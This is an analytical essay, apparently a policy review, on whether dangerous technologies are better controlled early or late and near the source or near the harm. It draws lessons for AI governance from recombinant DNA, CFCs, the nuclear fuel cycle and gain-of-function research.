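# Early or late control of dangerous technologies: what recombinant DNA, CFCs, nuclear fuel and gain-of-function research suggest for AI safety

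## What "upstream" and "downstream" mean, and how success is judged

Upstream control applies to the research, materials, equipment or production behind a technology, before it reaches its users. Downstream control covers its release, sale and use, and the response to any harm. A government that wants fewer deaths from a toxic pesticide can stop factories from making it, or it can license the farmers who spray it and teach doctors to treat poisoning. Most governments do some of both, but money and political attention are limited, so people who worry about a technology have to decide where to direct them.

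People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, face the same choice. They can press for limits on the chips and training that produce powerful models, or for rules on how companies release those models and how customers use them. AI is too young to have settled which works better, so older technologies have to supply the evidence. Four of them bear on the question:

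- recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms;
- the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the spent fuel, some of which can also yield material for bombs;
- chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy ozone high in the atmosphere;
- gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and which causes dispute when the organism is a pathogen.

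### The chain from research to harm

In 1985 Roger Kasperson and David Pijawka described technological hazards as a chain of events. Human needs give rise to wants, people choose a technology to satisfy them, the product or its waste is released, living things are exposed to it, and some are harmed. The US National Research Council's *Clean Ships, Clean Ports, Clean Oceans* (1995) applied this chain to rubbish thrown from ships. One of its examples was the plastic rings that hold six-packs of cans together, which can ensnare small animals.

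The ring illustrates a chain of six stages that fits most technologies. Research is a chemist's work on a cheap, tough plastic. The inputs are the resin and the moulding machines, and production is the factory making the rings. Release comes when a drinks company puts its cans on sale, use when somebody pulls off the last can and drops the ring overboard, and response when a volunteer cuts a gull free. A government could act at each stage: it could pay for research on plastics that break down in sunlight, tax the resin, forbid the factory to make durable rings, bar shops from selling them, fine people who litter, or fund the rescue of gulls. The first three stages are upstream and the last three are downstream. All of these controls except the fines and the gull rescue are also supply-side, meaning that they deny people the means to make or get a thing. A campaign to persuade drinkers to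 buy loose cans would be a demand-side control, which aims to reduce people's desire for the thing.

Sources differ on where upstream ends and downstream begins. In Kasperson and Pijawka's chain, preventing a release counts as upstream. The National Research Council concluded that most efforts to control ships' garbage had been downstream because they began after crews had brought the packaging on board. By that standard, even a rule that keeps garbage on the ship is downstream. Drawing the line between production and release is also a convention, but a useful one, because that line often separates a few makers from many users.

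### Place in the chain and date in a technology's life

Many writers say "upstream" when they mean "early". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews the literature on responsible innovation, a movement that asks researchers and funders to weigh social effects as they work. In that literature, "upstream" governance means governance that starts early. The two ideas are easy to confuse because research comes before products, but a government can still close the factories that make a product decades after it goes on sale. A ban on making six-pack rings in their fiftieth year of sale would be late, but it would be upstream because it acts on production. A rule about where people may fly drones would be downstream because it acts on use, even if it were passed before anyone owned one.

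If "early" means before a technology is in wide use, the four cases fall as follows.

| | Upstream (research, materials, equipment, production) | Downstream (release, sale, use, response) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76: biologists paused some experiments, and the US government then issued laboratory rules.<br>Nuclear fuel cycle, 1957–70: governments created an inspectorate for nuclear material, then a treaty that made inspection a duty for states without the bomb.<br>Gain-of-function research, 2014–17: the US government paused funding for some experiments on dangerous viruses. | A side measure from recombinant DNA, 1986: US agencies agreed how to review engineered organisms before their release or sale. |
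| **Late** | CFCs, 1987: governments agreed to cut production, more than fifty years after sales began. | A side measure from CFCs, 1978: the United States banned most spray cans that used them. |

The main control in all four cases is upstream. The cases therefore allow a fair comparison of early and late action near the source, but evidence on downstream control has to come from secondary measures. Whether some of the controls count as early or late is also open to argument. The nuclear treaty came early in the life of civil nuclear power but more than twenty years after the first bomb, and virologists had been altering viruses long before 2014.

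### The Collingridge dilemma

Early action meets little resistance, but the people who take it may not know what they are trying to prevent. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, made a general argument about this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, he wrote, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must have the power to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at once. While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

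*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Now the damage is well known, but it is hard to change how people build and use cars.

Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson thinks experience has refuted the starkest form of the dilemma, but in *Social Control of Technological Risks* he describes constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. He adds that they have a head start on the people it harms, because the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse.

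Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people cannot prove their decisions right and can only find and remove their errors. He concluded that they should choose technologies, and ways of developing them, that leave mistakes easy to correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can end quickly and cheaply. In practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs where nobody can say in advance what a remedy would cost. It also means keeping rival technologies available, and watching for errors after the decision as well as before it. His examples of technologies that make mistakes hard to correct included nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation schemes, which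 had long lead times and large units, and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure.

Much of this was lost as the dilemma became famous. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's work. These writers often reduce his advice to a search for errors and pass over his account of why institutions fail to correct themselves. One mechanism he described is the "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage of electricity build extra capacity, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then confirms the forecast. Competition can also hinder correction when rivals race along one path and stop looking for others. Experts can hinder it too, because their work tends to serve the large organisations that commission it. Collingridge also wanted scrutiny of entrenched technologies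 to continue for as long as debate was possible, so his work gives little support to the view that late control is futile.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, and Croy asks how anyone could know how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what will happen to it. That seems right, since an engineer who doesn't know what harm a plant may do can still see that it will take ten years to build and thirty to pay for itself. But whether the flexible alternative is worth its price depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, and on that point Croy is more convincing. He would settle for including some correctable options among those under development. He also points out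 that some effects are easier to predict than others, as those of the electric car were in 1990 compared with those of the petrol car in 1908.

Mistakes that nobody can undo are a harder problem, because advice to proceed by small, reversible steps is little help once an epidemic has begun. Collingridge replied that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that his criteria, taken seriously, might end new technology altogether. They also note that he never said precisely what he meant by "early" and "late", and that he assumed science to be much easier to control than markets. Genus and Stirling raise the opposite worry, that problems such as climate change call for large, rapid steps.

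### Measures of success

Suppose a country bans factories from making six-pack rings that do not break down in sunlight. Whether the law succeeds depends on which of five things we measure.

1. Compliance is whether the people whom a rule binds obey it. Here that means the factories changing their plastic.
2. Reduction of the hazard is whether there is less of the dangerous thing about. Factories may comply while importers bring in the old rings, and then as much durable plastic reaches the sea as before.
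3. Harm avoided is the difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that would have occurred without the rule. That imagined alternative is the counterfactual.
4. Benefits lost are whatever people give up: dearer packaging in this case, and in others a medicine that nobody developed or an experiment that nobody ran.
5. Durability is whether the effect survives a change of government, the arrival of new makers, and the invention of substitutes.

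Compliance is the easiest to observe and can mislead badly. Governments that sign a treaty promising only what they meant to do anyway will comply in full and change nothing. For this reason Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), compare what happened under a treaty with two other states of affairs: what would have happened without it, and the best result that the countries could have achieved together. The comparison yields a score between zero and one:

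effectiveness = (no-treaty outcome − actual outcome) ÷ (no-treaty outcome − best outcome)

If emissions would have been 100 without a treaty, fell to 70 with it, and could at best have fallen to 40, the treaty scores 30/60, or 0.5. If emissions would have fallen to 75 without the treaty, it scores only 5/35, or about 0.14. The score therefore depends on what emissions would have been without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Helm and Sprinz applied the method to two treaties on air pollution in Europe and found that both had helped but had fallen well short of the best achievable result.

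Lost benefits are as hard to identify as avoided harms, since an experiment that nobody ran has no results to examine, but they still matter in judging whether a control succeeded. Parson says the main and intended effects of most innovations are good. A control that prevented every accident by preventing all use would be hard to call a success, because it would prevent those good effects too.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

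Three of the four cases involve a feared event that was unlikely in any given year, such as the escape of an engineered microbe. When no such event occurs, supporters of a control tend to credit it, while sceptics tend to say there was never any danger. There is often too little evidence in the record to tell which side is right.

Statisticians meet the same difficulty in medicine. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence bound on the risk of roughly 3/n, known as the "rule of three". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. The new one caused none in its first 167 patients, but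 the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, so it could still have been twelve times as dangerous as the old one.

Fifty years of using a technology without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 6%, or roughly one catastrophe every seventeen years, assuming the years are alike and independent. Such a record also hardly distinguishes a perfect control from a useless one if the risk was low to begin with. If the annual risk with no control were one in a thousand, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe would already be 95%, and a perfect control would raise it only to 100%.

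What people conclude from a clean record therefore depends heavily on their prior beliefs. Winkler and colleagues show this with the contrast agent. An analyst who starts from the old agent's risk, and is 95% sure that the new one is no more than five times as bad, ends with an upper bound of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Even the starting assumptions that statisticians use to represent ignorance give widely different answers when the count is zero. A higher estimate is also not always more cautious. One of the three researchers had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disease was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for false alarms, but 5.3% using the best estimate, because assuming more false alarms made the disease seem less likely. Similarly, a pessimistic guess about a technology's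 danger makes any controls on it look more effective.

A count of zero harms may also mean that nobody looked for them. For example, a laboratory infection that the infected person mistook for flu will not appear in any count of accidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered and for how long.

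Investigators do better with things that happen often enough to count, such as minor leaks, near misses, or nuclear material missing from the accounts. These counts reflect the hazard more than the final harm, and inferring one from the other takes judgement. The inference is fairly direct for CFCs, because chemists can measure the gases in the air and the ozone above them. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that an altered virus will start a pandemic.

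## The arguments for acting early and for acting late

Because a clean record settles so little, people who disagree about when to control a technology argue largely from principle. The best-known principle for acting early is precaution. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) traces its classic wording to a 1998 conference at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin, whose participants wanted people to guard against threats to health and the environment before science had fully established cause and effect. The opposing principle is "permissionless innovation", which the policy analyst Adam Thierer describes in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) as the view that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance must show why.

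Each side holds its principle less strictly than its opponents suppose. Thierer accepts precaution in some cases, if a cost-benefit analysis supports it, and in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) he acknowledges that the precautionary principle has many versions, some stronger than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for early control in *Existential Risks* (2002), yet he warns that strong rules about the burden of proof "can easily become unreasonably simplistic". The sides disagree mainly about how dangerous technologies behave and how much anyone can know about that in advance.

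### The case for acting early and near the source

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release atomic energy. Alarmed, he asked the few physicists most likely to have the same idea not to publish it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the episode to discuss technologies that might let one person kill millions. When such a technology is new, it may require rare skills and equipment, so for several years only the staff of one kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening those staff more closely would reduce the danger, and governments could use the time to prepare for when anyone could misuse it.

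Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains why the number of actors matters. Suppose a step would harm everybody, any one group can take it alone, and each group has a small chance p of wrongly judging it safe. If n groups decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, that chance is about 10% for five groups and 87% for a hundred. Sandberg and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason to act while a technology is young, but it can also be a reason to control makers rather than users at any date, since makers are often far fewer.

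A young technology also has few defenders, because it is not yet entrenched. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach argues in *A Dangerous Master* for control at this stage, before something goes badly wrong. Legal systems tend to act later. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts mostly remedy obvious wrongs, and that legislators and officials often want evidence of harm before they act.

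Some steps also cannot be reversed. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may hold a black one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." His earlier paper gives the example of Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Living organisms are even harder to take back because they can keep multiplying after a single release.

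Finally, some harms may be too large to learn from. People learned to manage fires, car crashes and industrial accidents by experiencing many of them. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for a disaster that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. He concludes that people must foresee such threats and be willing to pay to prevent them.

Thierer's side has a good reply to the claim that young technologies have no interests attached. Few interests depend on new technologies, but older industries may want them restricted. Sandberg recounts that Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban, and Thierer complains of taxi commissions that tried to keep out ride-sharing companies. Early restrictions can also become entrenched, much as technologies do. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* describes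 how hard it is for a society to stop labelling a technology "too risky", even when new evidence points to safety. Its example is the European Union, where decades of research on genetically modified crops have not overcome the reluctance of the public and regulators. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that governments have invoked precaution to justify decisions on energy technologies that arguably owed more to politics and existing fears than to any evaluation.

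Control near the source may also fail for reasons that nobody can do much about. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and every explanation spread the idea further. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have removed those materials, and any student might eventually have rediscovered the method. Physics makes uranium enrichment difficult, but the next dangerous technology may not depend on anything so hard to make.

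### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a technology is probably impossible to prevent if it is feasible and has large commercial potential. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The proposal makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because a vaccine does more good if it is ready before the virus appears.

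Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of protective technology in *Differential technology development*. The examples here come from a separate chapter by Sandberg, one of those colleagues. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one largely unchanged but reduces the damage, as seat belts and crumple zones do in cars. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

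The idea can work only if somebody can tell which technologies raise or lower a risk and somebody can change their timing. Solar power is good evidence that timing can be changed. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so the people who bought expensive early modules also made later ones cheaper. At that rate, ten doublings would bring the price down to about 11% of where it began (0.8¹⁰). Sandberg regards the atomic bomb project and the Moon landings as poor models by comparison, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He also points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage here, because one generous funder can pay for a vaccine even if every other funder has wrongly turned it down.

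Such work is partly upstream and partly downstream, because the money goes into research but the vaccine or seat belt protects people during use or after exposure. It need not come early either, as the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) found that the approach may still help after a harmful technology has spread. Its proponents have become more modest. They first offered it as a principle for responsible innovation, but a 2023 revision describes it as "one lens" for generating options and no substitute for broader governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), gave it a new name.

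The harder condition is telling protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the American plan in the 1980s for a missile shield. Many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be readier to strike first, even though a shield sounds defensive. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen also returns to Bostrom's own 2002 list, which recommended surveillance and the early arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The list included superintelligence because it might help to control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and he objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

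Nielsen thinks the distinction holds in some cases, since better aircraft safety and flame-retardant building materials plainly reduce risk. It is harder to apply to the long-run effects of a new technology, which are what the idea is supposed to help with. He wants varied and independent people to judge such technologies, and to keep judging them as circumstances change. Sandberg likewise expects the approach to work best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and badly with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. The approach is therefore useful for deciding how to spend research money on vaccines, but much less so for deciding whether to develop a new kind of computer.

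### Technological restraint

Some technologies may be so dangerous that slowing them is not enough. Bostrom thinks it sensible to give up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might let a smaller plant produce material for bombs. But he rules out giving up new technology altogether, because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, argues that such restraint has been more common than people think. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons for spreading radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft for years before cost and danger ended the work. Maas thinks people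 underestimate how often this happens because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to machines that were never built.

Maas claims that restraint is possible but leaves open whether it would be wise for AI. He admits that motives are hard to separate. Some projects ended because officials thought they would not work, others because of feuds between departments, and only a few because of concern about risk or respect for a treaty. He also finds that restraint was easier when a project would take a long time to make any profit, had a single owner, or was unpopular with the public. These conditions are weak or absent in AI.

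Another limitation of his list is that governments may never have wanted the dropped projects very much, in which case we can learn little from those cases about technologies in high demand. Sandberg says bans on human reproductive cloning have succeeded because hardly anyone wants it. He examined a wider collection of bans and found none that worked perfectly. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or have strong reasons to get it.

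Nielsen replies that a ban can be worth having even if some people get around it, just as he locks his door although the locks would not stop a determined burglar. This argument holds for the many hazards whose harm grows with the amount that escapes control, since stopping 90% of that amount is a large success. It fails when one escape does all the damage, because stopping 90% of attempts may only postpone that damage. Bostrom had already observed that imperfect enforcement might be all we need for chemicals that destroy ozone, but that a single breach could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild.

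### The case for acting late and near the harm

Thierer writes that if governments make policy from fear of the worst case, "best-case scenarios will never come about". His favourite illustration, quoted in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, is that planes, trains and cars were all very dangerous at first, and a strict rule of precaution would have banned them before anyone could make them safer. *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond* reports a related criticism of the precautionary principle, that its users examine the risks of a technology closely but overlook the risks of regulating it.

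A second argument is that the danger often lies in how a technology is used. The same encryption protects a hospital's records and a gang's messages. Engineers can't remove fraud from email the way they can remove lead from petrol, because honest and dishonest messages pass through the same machinery. A control on a general-purpose tool therefore affects all its uses. Thierer would rather enforce existing law against the people who do harm, and leave the rest to education, social pressure and voluntary codes. The American government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s gives him some support. Sandberg reports that the export controls largely failed because code was so easy to move.

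The third advantage of waiting is experience. Car makers learned from real crashes what a seat belt or an airbag had to do, and could compare one design with another. Regulators writing a rule before the first crash would have had to guess. Sandberg notes that slow or uneven adoption helps, because harms then show up in some places while there is still time to protect others.

If a tool has both good and bad uses, that is a reason to act downstream, by regulating its use. Lost benefits and the value of experience are reasons only to wait, because a control introduced late can still apply to production.

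Thierer reads the Collingridge dilemma the same way. Elsewhere he describes it as little more than the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than law, with a remedy slipped in, which is to control the technology while it is new. He complains that scholars who favour that remedy call it "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance to avoid the word "precaution", and rarely say what officials should do. He expects people to adapt and muddle through, as they usually have. His complaint is fair to some of Collingridge's readers but not to Collingridge, who relied on trial and error himself. By Collingridge's standard, muddling through works when mistakes are easy to correct.

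The best reply to the case for acting late is that people often fail to learn from experience even when they have it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* describes two European Environment Agency volumes on the harms of past technologies, including industrial mercury and pesticides that damaged fertility. In some cases companies hid or ignored evidence of risk, and in others scientists played it down, sometimes under pressure. Evidence can also go unnoticed because the tests in use wouldn't reveal it. The Rathenau Institute's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* gives the example of neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, three of which were banned only after scientists and campaigners had shown that the earlier risk assessments were flawed. Waiting for experience is therefore a poor plan unless someone independent is measuring the harm and has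 the power to act on the findings.

### What each case needs

Early control needs a correct warning, and people have badly misjudged technologies they knew well. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it. American engineers translated it and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, still thinks people can foresee some dangers. This is easiest when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as it did with nuclear weapons. Physicists knew how much more energy a nuclear reaction releases than a chemical one long before anybody built a nuclear bomb.

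The warning also has to be specific enough to act on. Suppose there is a chance p that a technology will cause a harm of size H, and that a control would prevent a fraction e of the harm at a cost B in lost benefits. Leaving other costs aside, the control is worth having if

p × e × H > B

If H is 100, e is one half and B is 5, then p must be above 10%. A vague warning raises this threshold. Officials who do not know which experiment is dangerous have to restrict many harmless ones, which raises B, and they may miss the dangerous one anyway, which lowers e.

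If a very large H justifies a control even when p is tiny, the same reasoning justifies almost any control on almost anything, including technologies that might prevent another catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, makes this objection about powerful technologies such as AI, and adds that the people who steer technology will have motives besides the common good. Bostrom concedes that differential development makes no sense unless people have some clue to how dangerous a technology will be before they invent it. Ćirković, in another reply, proposes a map of possible technologies that would mark the dangerous ones in advance, which would settle the matter if anyone could make it.

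Late control works only if people can survive and reverse the harm. Thierer partly accepts this, and in Reason he allows for precaution against harm that is irreversible, immediate and catastrophic. Anyone who decides that control of a technology can safely wait for experience must therefore first judge that its worst failure will not be of that kind. Advocates of late control still need some foresight, though less than advocates of early control, because they do not have to say how the harm would come about. Requiring the harm to be "immediate" is also doubtful, because irreversible harm that builds up slowly may do as much damage as sudden harm, and people may notice it only when it is too late to prevent.

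How much harm is acceptable, provided humanity survives it, is partly a question of values. In 2002 Bostrom counted even the world wars as "mere ripples" in the long history of the species, since humanity recovered from them. By that standard trial and error is acceptable for nearly everything, but few governments could tell their citizens that. In 2019 he set a lower threshold, under which civilisation is devastated if 15% of the world's population dies or world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

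### Four disputed questions

Values aside, most of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

1. Can people judge a danger before anyone uses the technology? The early side needs them to identify the dangerous part closely enough to restrict it and leave the rest alone. The late side needs them at least to recognise a technology that could do irreversible harm.

2. Does control of an input hold? If every route to the harm needs the same scarce material or machine, inspectors can watch a few suppliers for a long time. If buyers find another supplier, or engineers find a method that does without the input, the control only buys time. That may still be useful if somebody uses the time to build a defence.

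3. Can late control catch up with a technology in wide use? Thierer's case depends on people being able to correct a mistake after they have discovered it. They may fail because users and manufacturers resist, because no substitute exists, or because the damage continues for decades after they remove its cause.

4. Does restriction displace the activity? In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, and private funders and some states paid for stem-cell work instead. Thierer expects inventors to move to countries with looser rules, which he calls "global innovation arbitrage". But displacement need not be complete. A US law of 2006 stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. According to Sandberg, some gamblers got round it, but it prevented the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans.

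## The argument for matching the point of control to the hazard

Those four questions may have different answers for different technologies. If so, neither end of the chain is always the better place to act, and people have to choose the point of control for each hazard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of risk management by Edward Parson, who teaches environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, supports this view. Parson agrees with Collingridge that control needs both knowledge and power, but he doubts that a technology's age determines how much of each people have. He looks instead at knowledge conditions and control conditions. Knowledge conditions are good when people understand what causes a risk and what would reduce it. Control conditions are good when somebody has the technical skill, legal authority and political support to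 act. Strong conditions of one kind can make up for weak conditions of the other.

### Risks that people managed well

New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new design of engine still burns fuel, and chemists can work out what will leave the exhaust pipe before anyone builds it. Parson writes that even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Most of the major successes in pollution control and safety involved harms of this kind. Control usually came late even though the harms were understood early. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them build cleaner ones. Supporters of control tended to lose at first, then win as the damage grew and engineers showed that remedies were affordable. Parson adds that this pattern counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay, since control comes too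 late if an ecosystem has already collapsed.

The worst accidents at nuclear power stations and on airliners are rare and have complex causes, so engineers can neither calculate the risk reliably nor learn it quickly from experience. But the conditions for controlling it are good. Technically competent organisations run a fairly small number of reactors, and aircraft come in standard designs. Engineers can add several layers of safeguards without knowing which one they will need, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Parson calls this approach embedded precaution.

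He counts nuclear power as a success because it has killed relatively few people. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and he cites a United Nations projection of 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. He concludes that the United States could replace coal with Chernobyl-style reactors, suffer three such disasters a year and still save thousands of lives. By those figures, the switch would save only about 1,100 lives a year, and if an earlier UN estimate of 10,000 cancer deaths is right, it would kill more people than coal does. His broader point still holds, since nothing like three Chernobyls a year has ever happened. But his verdict covers only accidents, and he lists the diversion of nuclear material to weapons among the most serious unresolved risks.

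Parson's remaining examples of success, if they are successes, are three scares about research itself: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, later experiments meant to let lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle accelerators that a few experts feared could destroy the Earth. Nobody could reliably quantify these dangers, and experts disagreed about whether they were real at all. Control was easier because public funders could refuse grants or attach conditions to them, private laboratories tended to follow the funders' lead, and the researchers were few enough to argue the matter out among themselves.

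He then doubts his own classification. In the DNA and accelerator cases, researchers assessed the risk and went ahead, and nothing bad happened. (The flu experiments were still under a funding pause when he wrote.) The assessments may have been sound, or they may have been a ritual that made people comfortable with a gamble, in which case humanity was "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". The doubt is fair, because a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. The two biological cases do show that funders and scientists could halt a line of research when they wanted to, but the conditions that made this possible are not evidence that resuming the research is safe.

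### Risks that people managed badly

Some harms reach people by a route nobody had thought of. In the 1950s A. J. Haagen-Smit discovered how car exhaust produced the smog over Los Angeles. In the early 1960s Rachel Carson drew attention to synthetic chemicals that build up in the fat of animals, and in the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that CFCs could destroy ozone. In each case the product was already in wide use. Scientists honestly disagreed about the new claim at first, companies with sales to protect joined the argument, and regulators sometimes lacked the powers they needed. Parson expects a new mechanism of harm to predict delay better than a new technology does. He also says these problems have gradually come under control, some more fully than others, so the main failings in managing them were slowness and quarrelling.

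Other risks depend on what people do with a technology. Drivers with more efficient cars drive further, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. Parson's other examples include drivers using smartphones, cheap ways of cooling the planet that might weaken the will to cut emissions, and genetic enhancement of children that might set parents competing. Nobody can work out such effects by studying the device alone. As with encryption, controlling the device would restrict good uses too. Controlling its use is also hard, because there are many users and the rules affect liberties that people value. Parson cites past attempts to limit harm from firearms, some by controlling the guns and some by controlling behaviour.

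AI belongs to Parson's last group, technologies with vague boundaries, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology, cloning and climate engineering. People give one name to a changing mixture of methods and aims, then argue for or against it. A rule based on the name may restrict harmless work and omit dangerous work. Researchers can also avoid the rule by slightly changing their methods, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Parson wrote before large language models, but the problem remains because "AI" covers both a spam filter and a system that writes software. A rule based on something measurable, such as an amount of computing power or a particular use, would avoid part of this problem.

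Parson's groups describe how hard a risk is to manage and suggest where to act. Reactor safety should be handled at the plant, risky experiments are easiest to stop at the funder, and making phones safe for drivers requires some rule about driving. The groups offer no such guidance when a capability is vague, cheap and widely held. His example is the gene-editing kit, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when he wrote. He thinks governments must either intervene earlier, in research and innovation, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". Because early controls would rest on weak knowledge, he wants expert bodies with the power to tighten, loosen or redraw them, and he admits that this would reduce democratic accountability. The proposal is in some tension with the rest of his article, because he recommends early control for some of the technologies that he expects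 rules to define badly. His reason is that controlling thousands of separate users would be even harder.

### Comparing one link with another

Economists have a more exact way to choose a point of control, at least for pollution. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, follows American petrol along its chain. It passes through about 150 refineries, 390 wholesale depots and 105,000 filling stations into 244 million vehicles. A regulator could act at any of these links. Leaving aside credits for voluntary cuts, the cost of choosing one is

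cost = remedies lost + (number of actors × cost of monitoring each) + damage from displacement

A control that acts too far from the harm gives people no reason to use some of the available remedies. If the United States had taxed the sulphur in coal instead of limiting what came out of the chimney, power companies would have bought cleaner coal but would have had no reason to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Drivers, by contrast, have no practical way to capture the carbon from petrol, so regulating refineries is nearly as effective as regulating cars, and much cheaper.

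The best link to regulate need not be the one furthest upstream. More firms extract oil around the world than own American refineries, so the chain is narrowest in the middle. A narrow link is a choke point if every route to the harm must pass through it. American refineries fall a little short of that standard because imported petrol, about 12% of American consumption, bypasses them. Mansur also expects the best link to change as monitoring gets cheaper, and thinks regulating 250 million vehicles directly may one day be feasible.

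Displacement can be worse when a control applies in the middle of a supply chain than when it applies further up or down. *Vertical Targeting and Leakage in Carbon Policy* (Bushnell and Mansur, 2011) presents a model in which a country that regulates its polluters directly can raise emissions abroad, while regulating either their suppliers or their customers lowers foreign emissions.

### Several layers of defence

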